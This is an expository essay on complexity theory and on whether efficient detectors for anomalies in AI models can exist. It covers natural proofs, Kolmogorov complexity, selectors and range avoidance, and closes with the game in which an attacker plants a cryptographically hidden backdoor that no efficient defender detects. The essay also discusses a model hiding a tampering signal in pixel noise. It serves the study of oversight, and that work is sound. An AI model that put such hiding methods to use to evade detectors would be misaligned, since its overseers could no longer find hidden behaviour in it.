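Existence does lead to construction in one important case. Suppose that SAT has small circuits, meaning that for each length of formula, some circuit of polynomial size correctly reports whether each formula of that length is satisfiable. Most theorists doubt this. But Bshouty, Cleve and colleagues (1996), in *Oracles and Queries That Are Sufficient for Exact Learning*, showed that a randomized algorithm can learn circuits in expected polynomial time if it has an NP oracle and receives a counterexample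 to each wrong guess. For SAT, the oracle can supply the counterexamples too, so the algorithm can find small circuits if they exist. The circuit it finds may be larger than the smallest one, but only by a polynomial factor.

Using an oracle for NP to build a circuit for SAT is useful, even though the oracle already solves SAT, because the circuit keeps working after the oracle is gone. Similarly, a safety engineer would be happy to carry out a demanding investigation once if it produced a detector that took little compute to run on every input.

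The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Start with every circuit that has a description of, say, 1,000 bits. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and by assumption at least one is correct.
2. Draw a random sample of the remaining candidates and combine them into one circuit that takes a majority vote.
3. Look for a counterexample, a formula on which the vote is wrong. If there is none, stop.
4. Discard every candidate that is wrong on the counterexample, and return to step 2.

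If all the candidates voted, every counterexample would remove at least half of them, because the majority was wrong. A thousand counterexamples would be enough to leave a single candidate. This is the halving algorithm, but a vote among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ circuits is far too large to compute. Tamon (2014) explains in *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* that a vote among polynomially many randomly chosen candidates is a good enough substitute.

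If fewer than a quarter of the remaining candidates are wrong on an input, and we draw 2,000 candidates at random, the chance that at least half of the sample is wrong on that input is at most e⁻²⁵⁰, by a standard bound. Even across all 2³⁰⁰ possible 300-bit inputs, the chance that the sample's vote fails on at least one input of this kind is below one in 10¹⁸. So if we find an input on which the vote is wrong, we can be practically certain that at least a quarter of the remaining candidates are wrong on it.

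Each counterexample therefore leaves at most three quarters of the candidates. Of the original 2¹⁰⁰⁰ circuits, at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ · (3/4)^k remain after k counterexamples, and this number falls below 1 when k exceeds 1000/log₂(4/3), which is about 2,409. No counterexample eliminates the correct circuit, so the process must stop within about 2,400 well-chosen formulas.

The algorithm stores the counterexamples rather than the candidate circuits, and uses the NP oracle to draw circuits that agree with every counterexample. The oracle can tell whether there is a circuit whose description starts with given bits and that gives the right answer on the stored formulas, because this question is in NP. The algorithm can therefore use the oracle to build such a circuit one bit at a time. Drawing one uniformly at random takes an additional technique, due to Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani.

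### The source of the counterexamples

In the third step, the oracle has to find a formula on which the vote is wrong. If the vote labels a satisfiable formula "unsatisfiable", a satisfying assignment proves the mistake, and an NP oracle can search for such a formula and assignment together. There is no obvious short proof of the opposite mistake, because nobody knows a short way to prove that an arbitrary formula is unsatisfiable.

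The reduction from finding to deciding gets around this. The algorithm uses the vote as the black box in the variable-by-variable procedure to try to construct an assignment, and it answers "satisfiable" only if that assignment satisfies the formula. This turns every false "yes" from the vote into a "no", so the only mistakes left are satisfiable formulas for which the procedure fails. The NP oracle can find one of these if any exist. At least one of the vote's answers during the procedure must have been wrong, and the oracle can identify which.

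*New Collapse Consequences of NP Having Small Circuits* (Köbler and Watanabe, 1998) generalized the result from SAT to every self-reducible problem, roughly one where the answers to smaller instances determine the answer to a larger one. The paper's main application was to the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems that extends NP with questions such as "is there a move that wins against every reply?" If NP has small circuits, randomized algorithms with an NP oracle can solve every problem in the hierarchy. Theorists usually take this as a reason to doubt that such circuits exist.

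We don't know whether the algorithm could do without randomness, and the question is probably hard to settle. *Relations and Equivalences Between Circuit Lower Bounds and Karp-Lipton Theorems* implies that a proof that it could would also establish a lower bound on circuit size that nobody has proved. Bshouty and colleagues have a deterministic version, but it needs a more powerful oracle, from the third level of the hierarchy. The number of counterexamples matters too. *LEARN-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds and Provability in Bounded Arithmetic* (Carmosino, Kabanets and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for some efficiently solvable problems, no efficient deterministic procedure that uses fewer than about log n/log log n counterexamples can construct circuits of nearly linear size. These problems may have no circuits of that size at all, so the result does not give an example of circuits that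 exist but cannot be found.

The oracle does not always have to be as strong as NP. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Volkovich showed that an MCSP oracle is enough for several larger classes, including PSPACE, the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If PSPACE has small circuits, a randomized algorithm that can ask for the minimum circuit size of any table can solve every problem in PSPACE. Nobody knows how to reduce finding a minimum circuit to deciding its size in general, but being able to decide the size can still help greatly in solving problems that have small circuits.

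### What a detector lacks

None of these papers considers detectors, but one can try the halving argument on advice strings. Suppose a 1,000-bit advice string turns the program D into a correct detector for a model M. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate strings, and the algorithm would need about 2,400 counterexamples, each consisting of an input and the correct answer, "usual" or "anomalous".

The algorithm can discard any candidate that flags a trusted input as anomalous. But no trusted input can rule out the worthless detector that labels everything "usual". The corresponding circuit for SAT labels every formula "unsatisfiable", and a single formula with a satisfying assignment rules it out. An anomaly doesn't come with comparable evidence. If somebody gives an engineer a plan for the vault and claims that the predicted footage is fake, there may be no short piece of evidence that an efficient program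 could check.

The argument holds where such evidence exists, as it does for numbers that pass the Fermat test. A factor proves that such a number is a Carmichael number, and a short witness can prove that it is prime, so an NP oracle could search for inputs on which a proposed primality test is wrong. A small circuit that tells primes from Carmichael numbers exists, and halving would find one using randomness and the oracle. However, this method does not derive the Miller–Rabin test from the Fermat test, because somebody first has to tell the algorithm that the two kinds of number differ in whether they have smaller factors. Nobody can yet say what the corresponding difference is for a neural network.

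In backdoor experiments, the experimenter can likewise produce as many labeled anomalies as the argument requires, but a defender who receives the network from a stranger has none.

More computing power would not fill this gap. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how AI has begun to deliver most of what people once hoped to get from a proof that P = NP, such as proofs of difficult theorems, while leaving cryptography intact. (P versus NP is still unsolved.) A very good search program might replace the NP oracle for drawing candidates that fit the examples, but it could not tell which inputs are anomalous unless somebody defined the term. If P did equal NP, every problem in the polynomial hierarchy would have an efficient algorithm, so any definition of "anomaly" within the hierarchy would give an efficient detector without any advice.

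MCSP has no known efficient algorithm, even though its input is the complete table of correct answers and the task is only to compress it. The detector problem is harder in this respect because there is no such table. A realistic model has far too many possible inputs to list, and nobody knows the correct answers for most of them.

### Choosing between two pieces of advice

The engineer might be able to get the advice from someone else, such as a rival lab or an AI system that nobody trusts, who claims that a given string makes D a correct detector. In the simplest version of this problem, two sources each offer a string, and the engineer knows that at least one is good but not which.

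A selector is an efficient algorithm that solves a problem with the help of two such advisers. In a simple selector for SAT, if the advisers disagree about a formula, the algorithm uses the one that answered "satisfiable" to construct an assignment, then checks whether it satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, that adviser gave a wrong answer somewhere, so the other one is reliable.

Hirahara and Watanabe (2019) proved in *On Nonadaptive Security Reductions of Hitting Set Generators* that an approximate version of MCSP also has a selector. The task is to estimate a function's minimum circuit size within a factor of 2^((1−ε)n), for some constant ε between 0 and 1. Their algorithm receives two circuits, one of which is guaranteed to solve the problem for a given ε. With high probability, the algorithm solves the problem less precisely, for a smaller constant δ.

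The paper mentions two ways to prove this. The easier to follow uses the approximate reduction from finding to deciding. Given a table, we run the search once with each adviser's circuit, keep any resulting circuit that matches the whole table, and take the smaller. If the table has a small circuit, the good adviser leads to one that is fairly small. If it has none, the bad adviser cannot produce one either, since any small circuit that matched the table would prove that the table has one. The answer is somewhat imprecise because the search finds circuits that are larger than necessary.

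Hirahara and Watanabe's actual proof intersects the sets of tables that the two advisers' circuits classify as complex, so the algorithm counts a table as complex only if both circuits do. Since the good circuit never classifies a simple table as complex, the combination doesn't either. A bad circuit could still spoil the combination by classifying hardly anything as complex, but almost all tables are complex, so a test on random tables would expose this.

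Both proofs need the advisers' circuits, not just black-box access to their answers, for the same reason as the approximate search did. The circuits that the search builds contain copies of the adviser's circuit, so they are small only if the adviser's circuit is small.

The intersection idea seems to carry over to detectors, though this is again an inference. Given two candidate detectors, the engineer accepts an output only if both classify it as usual. If one of them catches every anomaly, so does the pair. A bad detector can still cause false alarms, but the engineer can discard any detector that flags an input in the trusted set. With ten candidates and 100,000 trusted inputs, a detector that wrongly flags more than one normal input in a thousand would almost certainly fail this test. The remaining detectors together would then flag at most about 1% of normal inputs, provided that new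 inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones.

That is a useful way to combine a few detectors, but it requires a guarantee that one of them is correct. The obvious way to get this guarantee is to try every possible advice string, but that produces too many false alarms. Even if each of the roughly 10¹⁸ sixty-bit strings produced a detector that wrongly flags only one normal input in a billion, together they could flag every input.

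A true selector would avoid the false alarms and could handle longer lists by comparing candidates in pairs. Hirahara had shown earlier that a problem has a selector exactly when it is possible to do without advice of logarithmic length. For a model with a billion weights, such advice is a small multiple of 30 bits long. If detection had a selector and needed only this much advice, an efficient program could try every possible advice string and get the right answer without being given any advice, which would make the construction claim (2) true. Nobody has proposed a selector for detection, and SAT and approximate MCSP both seem to have one because one of the two answers has a checkable proof.

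### Plentiful objects that are hard to construct

In the cases so far, the object being sought may be extremely rare. The range avoidance problem shows that being common does not always make an object easier to find. In this problem, a circuit C has n input bits and m output bits, where m is larger than n, and the task is to find a string of m bits that C never outputs. With 300 input bits and 301 output bits, C has at most 2³⁰⁰ different outputs, so at least half of the 2³⁰¹ possible strings are correct answers. With 600 output bits instead, at most a fraction 2⁻³⁰⁰ of the strings are incorrect.

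Some instances are closely related to MCSP. If C takes the description of a small circuit and outputs that circuit's table of values, then a string that C never outputs is the table of a function with no small circuit. *A Note on Avoid vs MCSP* (2025) compares the two problems.

Picking a string at random solves range avoidance with probability at least 1/2, but theorists had no firm opinion on whether an efficient algorithm could solve it without randomness. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation, Range Avoidance, and Bounded Arithmetic* (Ilango, Li and Williams, 2023) gave the first evidence that none can. It proves, under two assumptions, that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm solves range avoidance, even if the output is longer than the input by any fixed polynomial factor. The first assumption is that a sufficiently secure form of indistinguishability obfuscation exists, which follows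 from assumptions that many cryptographers accept. The second is that NP differs from coNP, which means that no system of short, efficiently checkable proofs covers all unsatisfiable formulas.

The hard circuits in their proof have at most two different outputs, one of which is always the string of zeros. Such a circuit can be built from a logical formula and a string y, so that it outputs y if its input satisfies the formula and zeros otherwise. If a deterministic algorithm for range avoidance existed, it could be run on an obfuscated version of this circuit. When the formula is satisfiable, y is one of the circuit's outputs, so a correct algorithm can't return y. When the formula is unsatisfiable, the circuit outputs only zeros, whatever y is, and the obfuscation hides y. The algorithm then can't systematically avoid y, so it will return y for some choice of y and of the random bits used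 in the obfuscation. Anyone who knows this choice can rerun the algorithm and confirm the result, which proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short proof, contradicting the assumption about NP and coNP.

The refutation of ETH doesn't affect this theorem, which needs only the weaker assumption that NP and coNP differ. Ilango and colleagues also have a version that uses weaker obfuscation and a stronger hypothesis about how long it takes to prove that a circuit never outputs 1. This version also appears unaffected, because the new algorithm applies to formulas with short clauses, and converting a general circuit into such a formula adds too many variables.

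For detectors, the most suggestive part of the work may be a remark about short lists. Under plausible assumptions, an efficient deterministic algorithm can list polynomially many strings such that, for every circuit of a given size, at least one string on the list is outside the circuit's range. But without an NP oracle, the algorithm apparently cannot identify which one. An engineer with a list of advice strings, at least one of them good, would have the same trouble identifying a good one.

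Otherwise the analogy is weak. Random guessing solves range avoidance almost immediately, whereas a random string of 1,000 bits has next to no chance of being the key to a model's internal encoding. Also, the theorem rules out only deterministic algorithms. Training a neural network uses a lot of randomness, from the initial weights to the order of the data, and a search for a detector could use any amount.

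## Do natural proofs rule out a general test for hidden structure?

Random guessing solves range avoidance, but nobody knows an efficient way to confirm that a guess was right. The same is true of finding a function without a small circuit. A function of 20 inputs has a table of 1,048,576 entries, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Each gate in a 1,000-gate circuit takes 22 bits to describe, so there are at most 2^22,000 such circuits. A random table therefore almost never has a circuit of that size, but no known efficient test can confirm that a particular table has none.

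A general test for hidden structure would use only a function's behavior and reject the function whenever a small circuit could produce that behavior, however well disguised the structure was. Razborov and Rudich (1999) showed in *Natural Proofs* that, under a widely held cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can do this and still accept a substantial fraction of random functions.

### The three conditions

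Razborov and Rudich wanted to explain why P ≠ NP is so hard to prove. One way to prove it would be to show that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, and theorists had already proved many similar lower bounds for weaker kinds of circuit. Each proof relied on a property that the hard function has and that no function with small circuits of that kind has.

Let Fₙ be the set of all functions from n bits to one bit, and let Cₙ be the subset of functions with the property. Razborov and Rudich stated three conditions:

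- Constructive: given the table of f, an algorithm decides whether f is in Cₙ in time 2^O(n), which is polynomial in the table's length N = 2ⁿ.
- Large: |Cₙ| ≥ 2^(−O(n)) · |Fₙ|. In other words, a random function has the property with probability at least 1/N^k for some fixed k.
- Useful: for every constant k, once n is large enough, every function in Cₙ needs more than n^k gates.

A property is natural if it contains a subset that is both constructive and large. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) uses a modern version of this definition, in which the algorithm may be randomized and must accept at least half of all functions.

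The lower bounds for parity are a simple example. Parity outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The bounds apply to AC⁰ circuits, which have a constant number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, where each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. For any small AC⁰ circuit, one can fix most of the inputs so that the output no longer depends on the rest, but parity still depends on every input that remains free. The property is therefore that, for a suitable k, no way of fixing all but k inputs makes the function constant.

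With n = 20 and k = 6, there are about 635 million ways to fix 14 of the 20 inputs. A computer can check them all against the table, so the property is constructive. The property is also large. Once 14 inputs are fixed, a random function has 64 random values on the remaining 6 inputs, and the probability that they are all equal is 2⁻⁶³. The chance that any of the 635 million cases makes a random function constant is therefore below one in ten billion.

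Razborov and Rudich found that all the lower-bound proofs then known for non-monotone circuits (those that may use NOT gates) were natural or could be recast in natural form. The recasting can take work, and "natural proof" has no rigorous definition. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) explains that the formal notion is the natural property, and that a theorem that no such property exists rules out every proof from which someone could extract one.

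### Why the test would break cryptography

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a longer string that efficient tests cannot distinguish from a random one. Suppose a generator G turns k bits into 2k bits, and some property is constructive, large and useful against polynomial-size circuits. The following steps turn the property into an attack on G.

1. Build a function from G. Put a random k-bit key at the root of a binary tree, apply G to it, and give one half of the result to each child. Continue in this way for n levels. An n-bit input y describes a path down the tree, and f(y) is the first bit of the string at the end of the path. Computing f(y) takes n applications of G. If k = n^c for some constant c, the function f therefore has a circuit of polynomial size.
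2. Run the test on f. Because the property is useful, the test rejects f for every key once n is large enough. Because the property is large, the test accepts a random function with probability at least 2^(−O(n)). So it distinguishes f from a random function, if only slightly.
3. Find where the difference arises. Start with random strings at the ends of all the paths, and replace random pairs of strings with outputs of G, one node at a time, until the whole tree is genuine. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 replacements, so at least one of them changes the acceptance rate by 2^(−O(n)) or more. Just before and just after that replacement, the trees differ only in whether one pair of strings is random or came from G. The test can therefore distinguish G's output from a random string.
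4. Count the cost. Because the property is constructive, the attack takes time 2^O(n), which is 2^O(k^(1/c)). Since c can be as large as we like, the attack is very cheap relative to the length of the key.

The contradiction requires a generator that resists such an attack. Razborov and Rudich assume that, for some δ > 0, there is a generator whose output no circuit with fewer than 2^(k^δ) gates can distinguish from random, even with an advantage as small as 2^(−k^δ). They mention one based on discrete logarithms, for which theorists believed δ = 1/3 holds. With c = 4 and n = 100, its key would have 100 million bits, and breaking it should take about 2⁴⁶⁴ gates. A test running in time cubic in the table's length would need only about 2³⁰⁰ steps.

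This assumption is stronger than the existence of one-way functions, which only guarantees generators that are secure against polynomial-time attacks. The refutation of ETH does not rule it out, because for every δ below 1, the new SAT algorithm takes longer than 2^(n^δ) once n is large enough.

Some versions of the barrier hold without any unproven assumption. Razborov and Rudich proved that no test computable in AC⁰ can be large and also useful against AC⁰ circuits with added parity gates. This explains why the known lower bounds for such circuits needed more powerful tests, such as computing the rank of a matrix. They also proved unconditionally that no natural proof can show that the discrete logarithm needs exponential-size circuits. Such a proof would provide an attack on the generator based on discrete logarithms that is fast enough to contradict the proof's conclusion.

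### From behavior to weights

Nobody appears to have applied the natural proofs barrier to anomaly detection or interpretability, so its lesson for detectors is an inference.

Suppose the vault predictor's footage is slightly grainy, and consider the last bit of one pixel as a function of the plan. The bit might be noise, or it might record whether the model predicts tampering, encrypted by adding the output of a pseudorandom function. In the second case a small circuit computes the bit, but under Razborov and Rudich's assumption, no efficient test can distinguish its truth table from a random one, even given the complete table and time polynomial in the table's length. Any practical detector would have far less data and time. Under that assumption, then, no efficient general test can detect structure from behavior alone.

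An engineer who has the weights also has the key in some form, because a network that computes the encrypted bit must contain it, and anyone who finds the key can decode the grain. It is hard to tell from a table alone whether a small circuit could have produced it, but an engineer who holds such a circuit already knows that one could. The engineer wants to know how the circuit arrives at its output, and the barrier does not apply to that question. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) does not discuss natural proofs, but it does state that detecting mechanistic anomalies may require reasoning about a model's internal structure. Whether obfuscation can hide that structure is a separate question.

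Access to code does not make every problem of this kind easy. In white-box learning, which Goldberg and colleagues survey, the learner receives a program that generates labeled examples and must produce a rule for labeling new ones. For example, the program could draw a random string r, output F(r) as the example, and output the first bit of r as the label, where F is a one-way function that never maps two strings to the same output. Anyone can run this program to make many correctly labeled examples, but labeling an example that someone else made may still require inverting F. Likewise, a program that generates honest and tampered plans along with their labels would not automatically provide a detector.

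White-box learning is possible in full generality exactly when auxiliary-input one-way functions do not exist. These are families of publicly described functions for which no single efficient algorithm can invert every function in the family. In full generality, the learner has to match the best possible labeling rule, even if that rule has no small circuit. The detector problem is closer to a restricted version, in which the learner only has to match the best circuit of a fixed polynomial size. Nobody has shown that this version is hard if auxiliary-input one-way functions exist. The question dates from 2009, and Goldberg and colleagues still list it as open.

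A detector could also be limited to one class of models. Efficient tests exist for AC⁰, as the parity example shows, but limiting the detector to neural networks of modest depth probably would not avoid the barrier. Goldberg and colleagues describe threshold circuits as a discrete analogue of neural networks, since each gate compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Williams (2012), in *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization*, points out that the barrier already applies to threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size.

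Advice helps a test only if it concerns the particular function being tested. Razborov and Rudich's proof also covers tests that receive different advice for each input length n, even if the advice is as long as the table. The key to the encrypted grain, however, is advice about one function, and a short program can use it to recompute every value and confirm the hidden rule. The barrier therefore does not apply to detectors that rely on advice about a single model.

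### When recognizing structure is enough to find it

Some classes of circuit do have a natural property. *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2016) showed how to turn such a property into an algorithm that finds a circuit for a given function, rather than only recognizing that the function has structure.

Their main application is the first learning algorithm of any kind for AC⁰[p], which is AC⁰ with additional gates that check whether the number of ones among their inputs is divisible by a prime p. The algorithm can query the function it is learning on any input. In quasi-polynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential, it finds a circuit that is correct on all but a 1/poly(n) fraction of inputs.

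The method uses the Nisan–Wigderson generator. Given a function f and a random seed, this generator selects many slightly overlapping pieces of the seed, applies f to each and outputs the results as one string. Its usual purpose is to turn a hard function into pseudorandom bits, but Carmosino and colleagues apply it to an easy function, so that it fails. They call this a "play-to-lose" argument:

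1. If f has a small circuit, each string the generator outputs is the table of another function with a fairly small circuit. The natural property rejects all these strings but accepts many random ones, so it distinguishes the generator's output from random.
2. By an argument due to Andrew Yao, an algorithm that can distinguish a source of bits from random can also predict the source's next bit slightly better than chance. Here the next bit is a value of f. The earlier bits are also values of f, which the learner can ask for. This gives a circuit that agrees with f on slightly more than half of all inputs.
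3. To improve the accuracy, the learner applies the first two steps to a function h that combines many values of f. The construction of h guarantees that even a weak circuit for h leads to a circuit that computes f on most inputs.

A stronger lower bound gives a faster learner. If a property is useful only against fairly small circuits, the generator has to produce a long string, and the learning time grows with the length of that string. Learning polynomial-size circuits in polynomial time requires a property useful against circuits of exponential size. For general circuits, *Learning algorithms from circuit lower bounds* (2020) states that if a property is useful against circuits of size n^d, then circuits of size 2^O(n^γ) can learn every function that has a circuit of size n^(dγ/a), for some absolute constant a and any γ between 0 and 1.

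The result also narrows the gap between deciding whether a function has a small circuit and finding one. An efficient algorithm for MCSP would provide an excellent natural property. Carmosino and colleagues therefore conclude that if such an algorithm exists, another can take any function with a circuit of size s and find a circuit of size poly(s) that computes it on almost all inputs. That circuit would not necessarily be the smallest.

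These algorithms are guaranteed to be accurate only on inputs chosen uniformly at random, and the learner must be able to choose its own queries. According to *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (2023), it is open whether natural properties lead in general to learners that need only random examples from an unknown distribution. *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* (2024) extended the result for AC⁰[p] to a larger class, but extending it to all polynomial-size circuits would conflict with cryptography. As *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains, if any one-way function exists, no efficient algorithm can learn all such circuits, even from uniformly random inputs and with queries of its choice.

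Learning the vault predictor in this way would not help its owner much. The result would be a second circuit that produces the same outputs, except perhaps on a small fraction of inputs, which might well include rare anomalies. Learning the detector itself would be more useful, but every query would then require a label that nobody can supply.

### Tests that may guess

Razborov and Rudich's barrier applies to tests that efficiently determine whether a function is hard. A lower bound proof might instead rely on short certificates of hardness that are easy to check but difficult to find. Rudich extended the barrier to such proofs in 1997. Tzameret and Zhang give the definitions and develop the theory further in *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness*.

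A test that may guess accepts a string if any guess at a certificate passes its check. No ordinary generator is safe from such a test, which could guess the key, run the generator and compare the results. Rudich therefore required the test to certify randomness. For a generator g, the test D breaks g only if

P[D(y) = 1] − P[D(g(x)) = 1] ≥ 1/s,

where y is a random string, x is a random key and s is the size of the test. The order of the two terms matters. A test that guesses the key accepts every output of the generator and at most half of all random strings, so the difference is negative.

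Rudich called a generator a super-bit if it stretches its key by one bit and resists all such tests smaller than 2^(n^ε), for some ε > 0. If super-bits exist, no property with short certificates can be both large and useful against polynomial-size circuits. Rudich conjectured that a generator based on the subset-sum problem is a super-bit, and Tzameret and Zhang know of no other candidate.

The theorem also suggests, though this too is an inference, what can be proved to an auditor who sees only a model's behavior. If there is a hidden rule, a small circuit that reproduces the behavior is always a short proof of it, but there is generally no short proof that a hidden rule is absent. Someone who knows the key to the predictor's grain could prove that the grain carries a message, but if the grain is noise, the manufacturer probably cannot prove that it is.

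Rudich also defined demi-bits, which only have to resist tests that never accept any of the generator's outputs. Assuming that demi-bits exist is weaker than assuming that super-bits exist, and nobody knows whether it is enough for the barrier. The proof for super-bits begins by stretching one extra bit into many. Tzameret and Zhang showed how to stretch one extra demi-bit into n^c for any constant c below 1, which is still too few for the barrier. Before their work, nobody knew whether even two were possible. *Hardness of Range Avoidance* (2025) uses demi-bits in place of the strong obfuscation assumptions of earlier work on range avoidance.

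### Which condition to give up

A lower-bound proof can avoid the barrier by violating constructivity or largeness. Williams proved that violating constructivity is impossible for an important family of lower bounds, even though proving that a function is hard does not seem to require an efficient algorithm for recognizing hardness.

The family concerns NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. For the standard circuit classes, Williams showed that NEXP contains a problem without polynomial-size circuits from the class exactly when a polynomial-time algorithm with O(log n) bits of advice computes a property that is useful against the class. Here, a property is useful if, for infinitely many n, it holds for at least one function and for none with small circuits. So any proof of such a lower bound implies that an efficient test exists, even if none appears in the proof. Williams had earlier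 proved a lower bound of this type using an algorithm only slightly faster than brute force. The equivalence shows that an efficient test exists here too, although the proof appeared non-constructive, and Williams derived an explicit one.

According to *Almost-natural proofs* (2008), slightly relaxing the remaining condition, largeness, is enough to avoid the barrier. Under the same kind of assumption that Razborov and Rudich make, some properties are constructive, useful and almost large.

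A detector has no obvious need for largeness, because it only has to classify one model's inputs correctly and does not have to handle random functions. Williams's theorem is therefore somewhat encouraging, though indirectly, since it shows that efficient tests for narrow purposes can exist where a general test probably cannot. The advice in the theorem is also very short, but it depends only on n, so the theorem does not show how much advice about a particular model a detector would need.

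The barrier will probably depend on unproven assumptions for a long time. Williams showed that ruling out efficiently computable natural properties is equivalent to a strong form of derandomization, which means replacing the random bits in algorithms with bits that small circuits can generate. An unconditional proof that no such property is useful against polynomial-size circuits would prove P ≠ NP.

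### Shortest programs and one-way functions

Natural properties must never accept a function with a small circuit, but a test for structure could be useful in practice even if it made occasional mistakes. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity gives an exact condition for when such tests exist.

If we look for the shortest program that prints a given string x, the number of bits in that program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x). A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program, while most strings have no program much shorter than the string itself. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand can be compressed by more than 10 bits. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every string. The time-bounded version, Kᵗ(x), counts only programs that output x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. An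 algorithm can compute it by trying all short programs, but this takes exponential time.

A million pseudorandom bits generated from a 256-bit key look random, but their Kᵗ is little more than 256 plus the length of the generator's code. So computing Kᵗ would reveal hidden structure in any record of a model's behavior if a short, fast program could have produced the record.

Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomized algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings, for all sufficiently large n. The theorem holds for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, for any constant ε > 0.

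To get a one-way function from the hardness of Kᵗ, Liu and Pass use a function that takes a length ℓ and a string of n + c bits, where c is a constant. It runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, then outputs ℓ together with the result. Anyone who can invert this function can compute Kᵗ(z) by trying to invert it on (ℓ, z) for each ℓ in turn. The smallest ℓ that works is the length of the shortest program for z.

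A counting argument shows that an inverter that fails rarely enough on this function's outputs also fails rarely on random strings. If the shortest program for z has w bits, the function outputs (w, z) with probability at least 2^(−w)/(n + c). The probability of drawing z at random is 2⁻ⁿ, which is at most 2^c · (n + c) times larger, since w is at most n + c. The inverter's failure rate on random strings is therefore at most 2^c · (n + c) times its failure rate on the function's outputs.

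This method finds the shortest program as well as its length. Liu and Pass conclude that finding the program and finding its length are equally hard on average, in the sense of their theorem. Unfortunately, this is because both are hard if one-way functions exist. The corresponding question for minimum circuits in the worst case is open.

The other direction starts from a pseudorandom generator, which exists if one-way functions do. The generator's outputs have low Kᵗ and random strings have high Kᵗ, so an algorithm that always computed Kᵗ correctly would break the generator. But the algorithm is allowed to make some mistakes. If the generator stretches 500 bits to 1,000, its outputs make up at most a 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ fraction of all 1,000-bit strings, so the algorithm could be wrong on every output and still be right on almost all strings of that length.

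Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that adds only a few bits and loses very little of the randomness in its key. If it stretched 990 bits to 1,000 and never produced the same output twice, its outputs would be about a thousandth of all strings. An algorithm that erred on one string in ten thousand would then have to be right on about 90% of them. (The real construction adds a larger multiple of log n bits, to leave room for the generator's own code.)

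Even a rough estimate of Kᵗ runs into the same obstacle. For a random n-bit string, answering n is correct to within d log n bits with probability at least 1 − 1/n^d. By Liu and Pass's theorem, any efficient algorithm that did slightly better than this would break one-way functions.

### Learning without one-way functions

If one-way functions did not exist, prediction would be much easier. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed in 1990 that one-way functions exist exactly when universal extrapolation is infeasible. Universal extrapolation means taking the beginning of a string produced by any efficient randomized program and sampling a continuation with the right probabilities.

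Goldberg and colleagues describe a 1993 result of Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton that breaking every pseudorandom generator would also make it possible to learn functions on average. If one efficient process chooses the function and another chooses the inputs, an efficient learner could predict the function's values on new inputs better than chance.

Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima proved a stronger result from a stronger assumption. They showed that if every NP problem is easy on typical inputs, an efficient algorithm can learn every function with polynomial-size circuits, as long as an efficient process generates the inputs. When no small circuit fits the labels perfectly, the algorithm still does almost as well as the best small circuit.

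The method also depends on Kᵗ. Suppose a sample contains 100,000 inputs with yes-or-no labels. Random labels take about 100,000 bits to describe, beyond the description of the inputs. If a circuit with 1,000 gates and 20 input bits produced the labels, 22,000 bits are enough. An algorithm that estimates Kᵗ can tell the two cases apart, and Yao's argument converts such an algorithm into one that predicts labels.

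Goldberg and colleagues note that if one-way functions exist, as most cryptography assumes, then even weak guarantees of this kind are impossible for unrestricted circuits. They add that this does not contradict the success of machine learning, because practical algorithms come with no such guarantee. Training might therefore find a good detector for a realistic model even if no method works for every model.

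The absence of cryptography would not by itself provide a detector either. If auxiliary-input one-way functions did not exist, an engineer with a program that generates honest and tampered plans could find random choices that could have produced a new plan and check how the program labels them. But to write that program, the engineer would need the labeled examples of tampering that they lack.

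## Can cryptography hide an anomaly from every detector we could construct?

The natural proofs barrier concerns tests that use only a function's behavior, but an engineer usually has the model's weights too. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant an anomaly in a circuit so that no efficient algorithm recognizes it, even given the complete circuit and the anomalous input. The paper also identified classes of function for which detection is easy, in one case as fast as running the model once.

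### The backdoor game

A backdoor is a modification that changes a model's output on a secret trigger and on almost no other input. Christiano and colleagues define detection through a game between an attacker and a defender. Every function in the game takes n bits, returns one bit and belongs to a class F that both players know, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's algorithm, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from F.
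2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, and the probability that it differs from f on a random input must be at most ε.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting wins if the function was f, and rejecting wins if it was f*.

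The defender gets a full description of one function and can run it on further random inputs, but never sees the other function. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The class F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some algorithm wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

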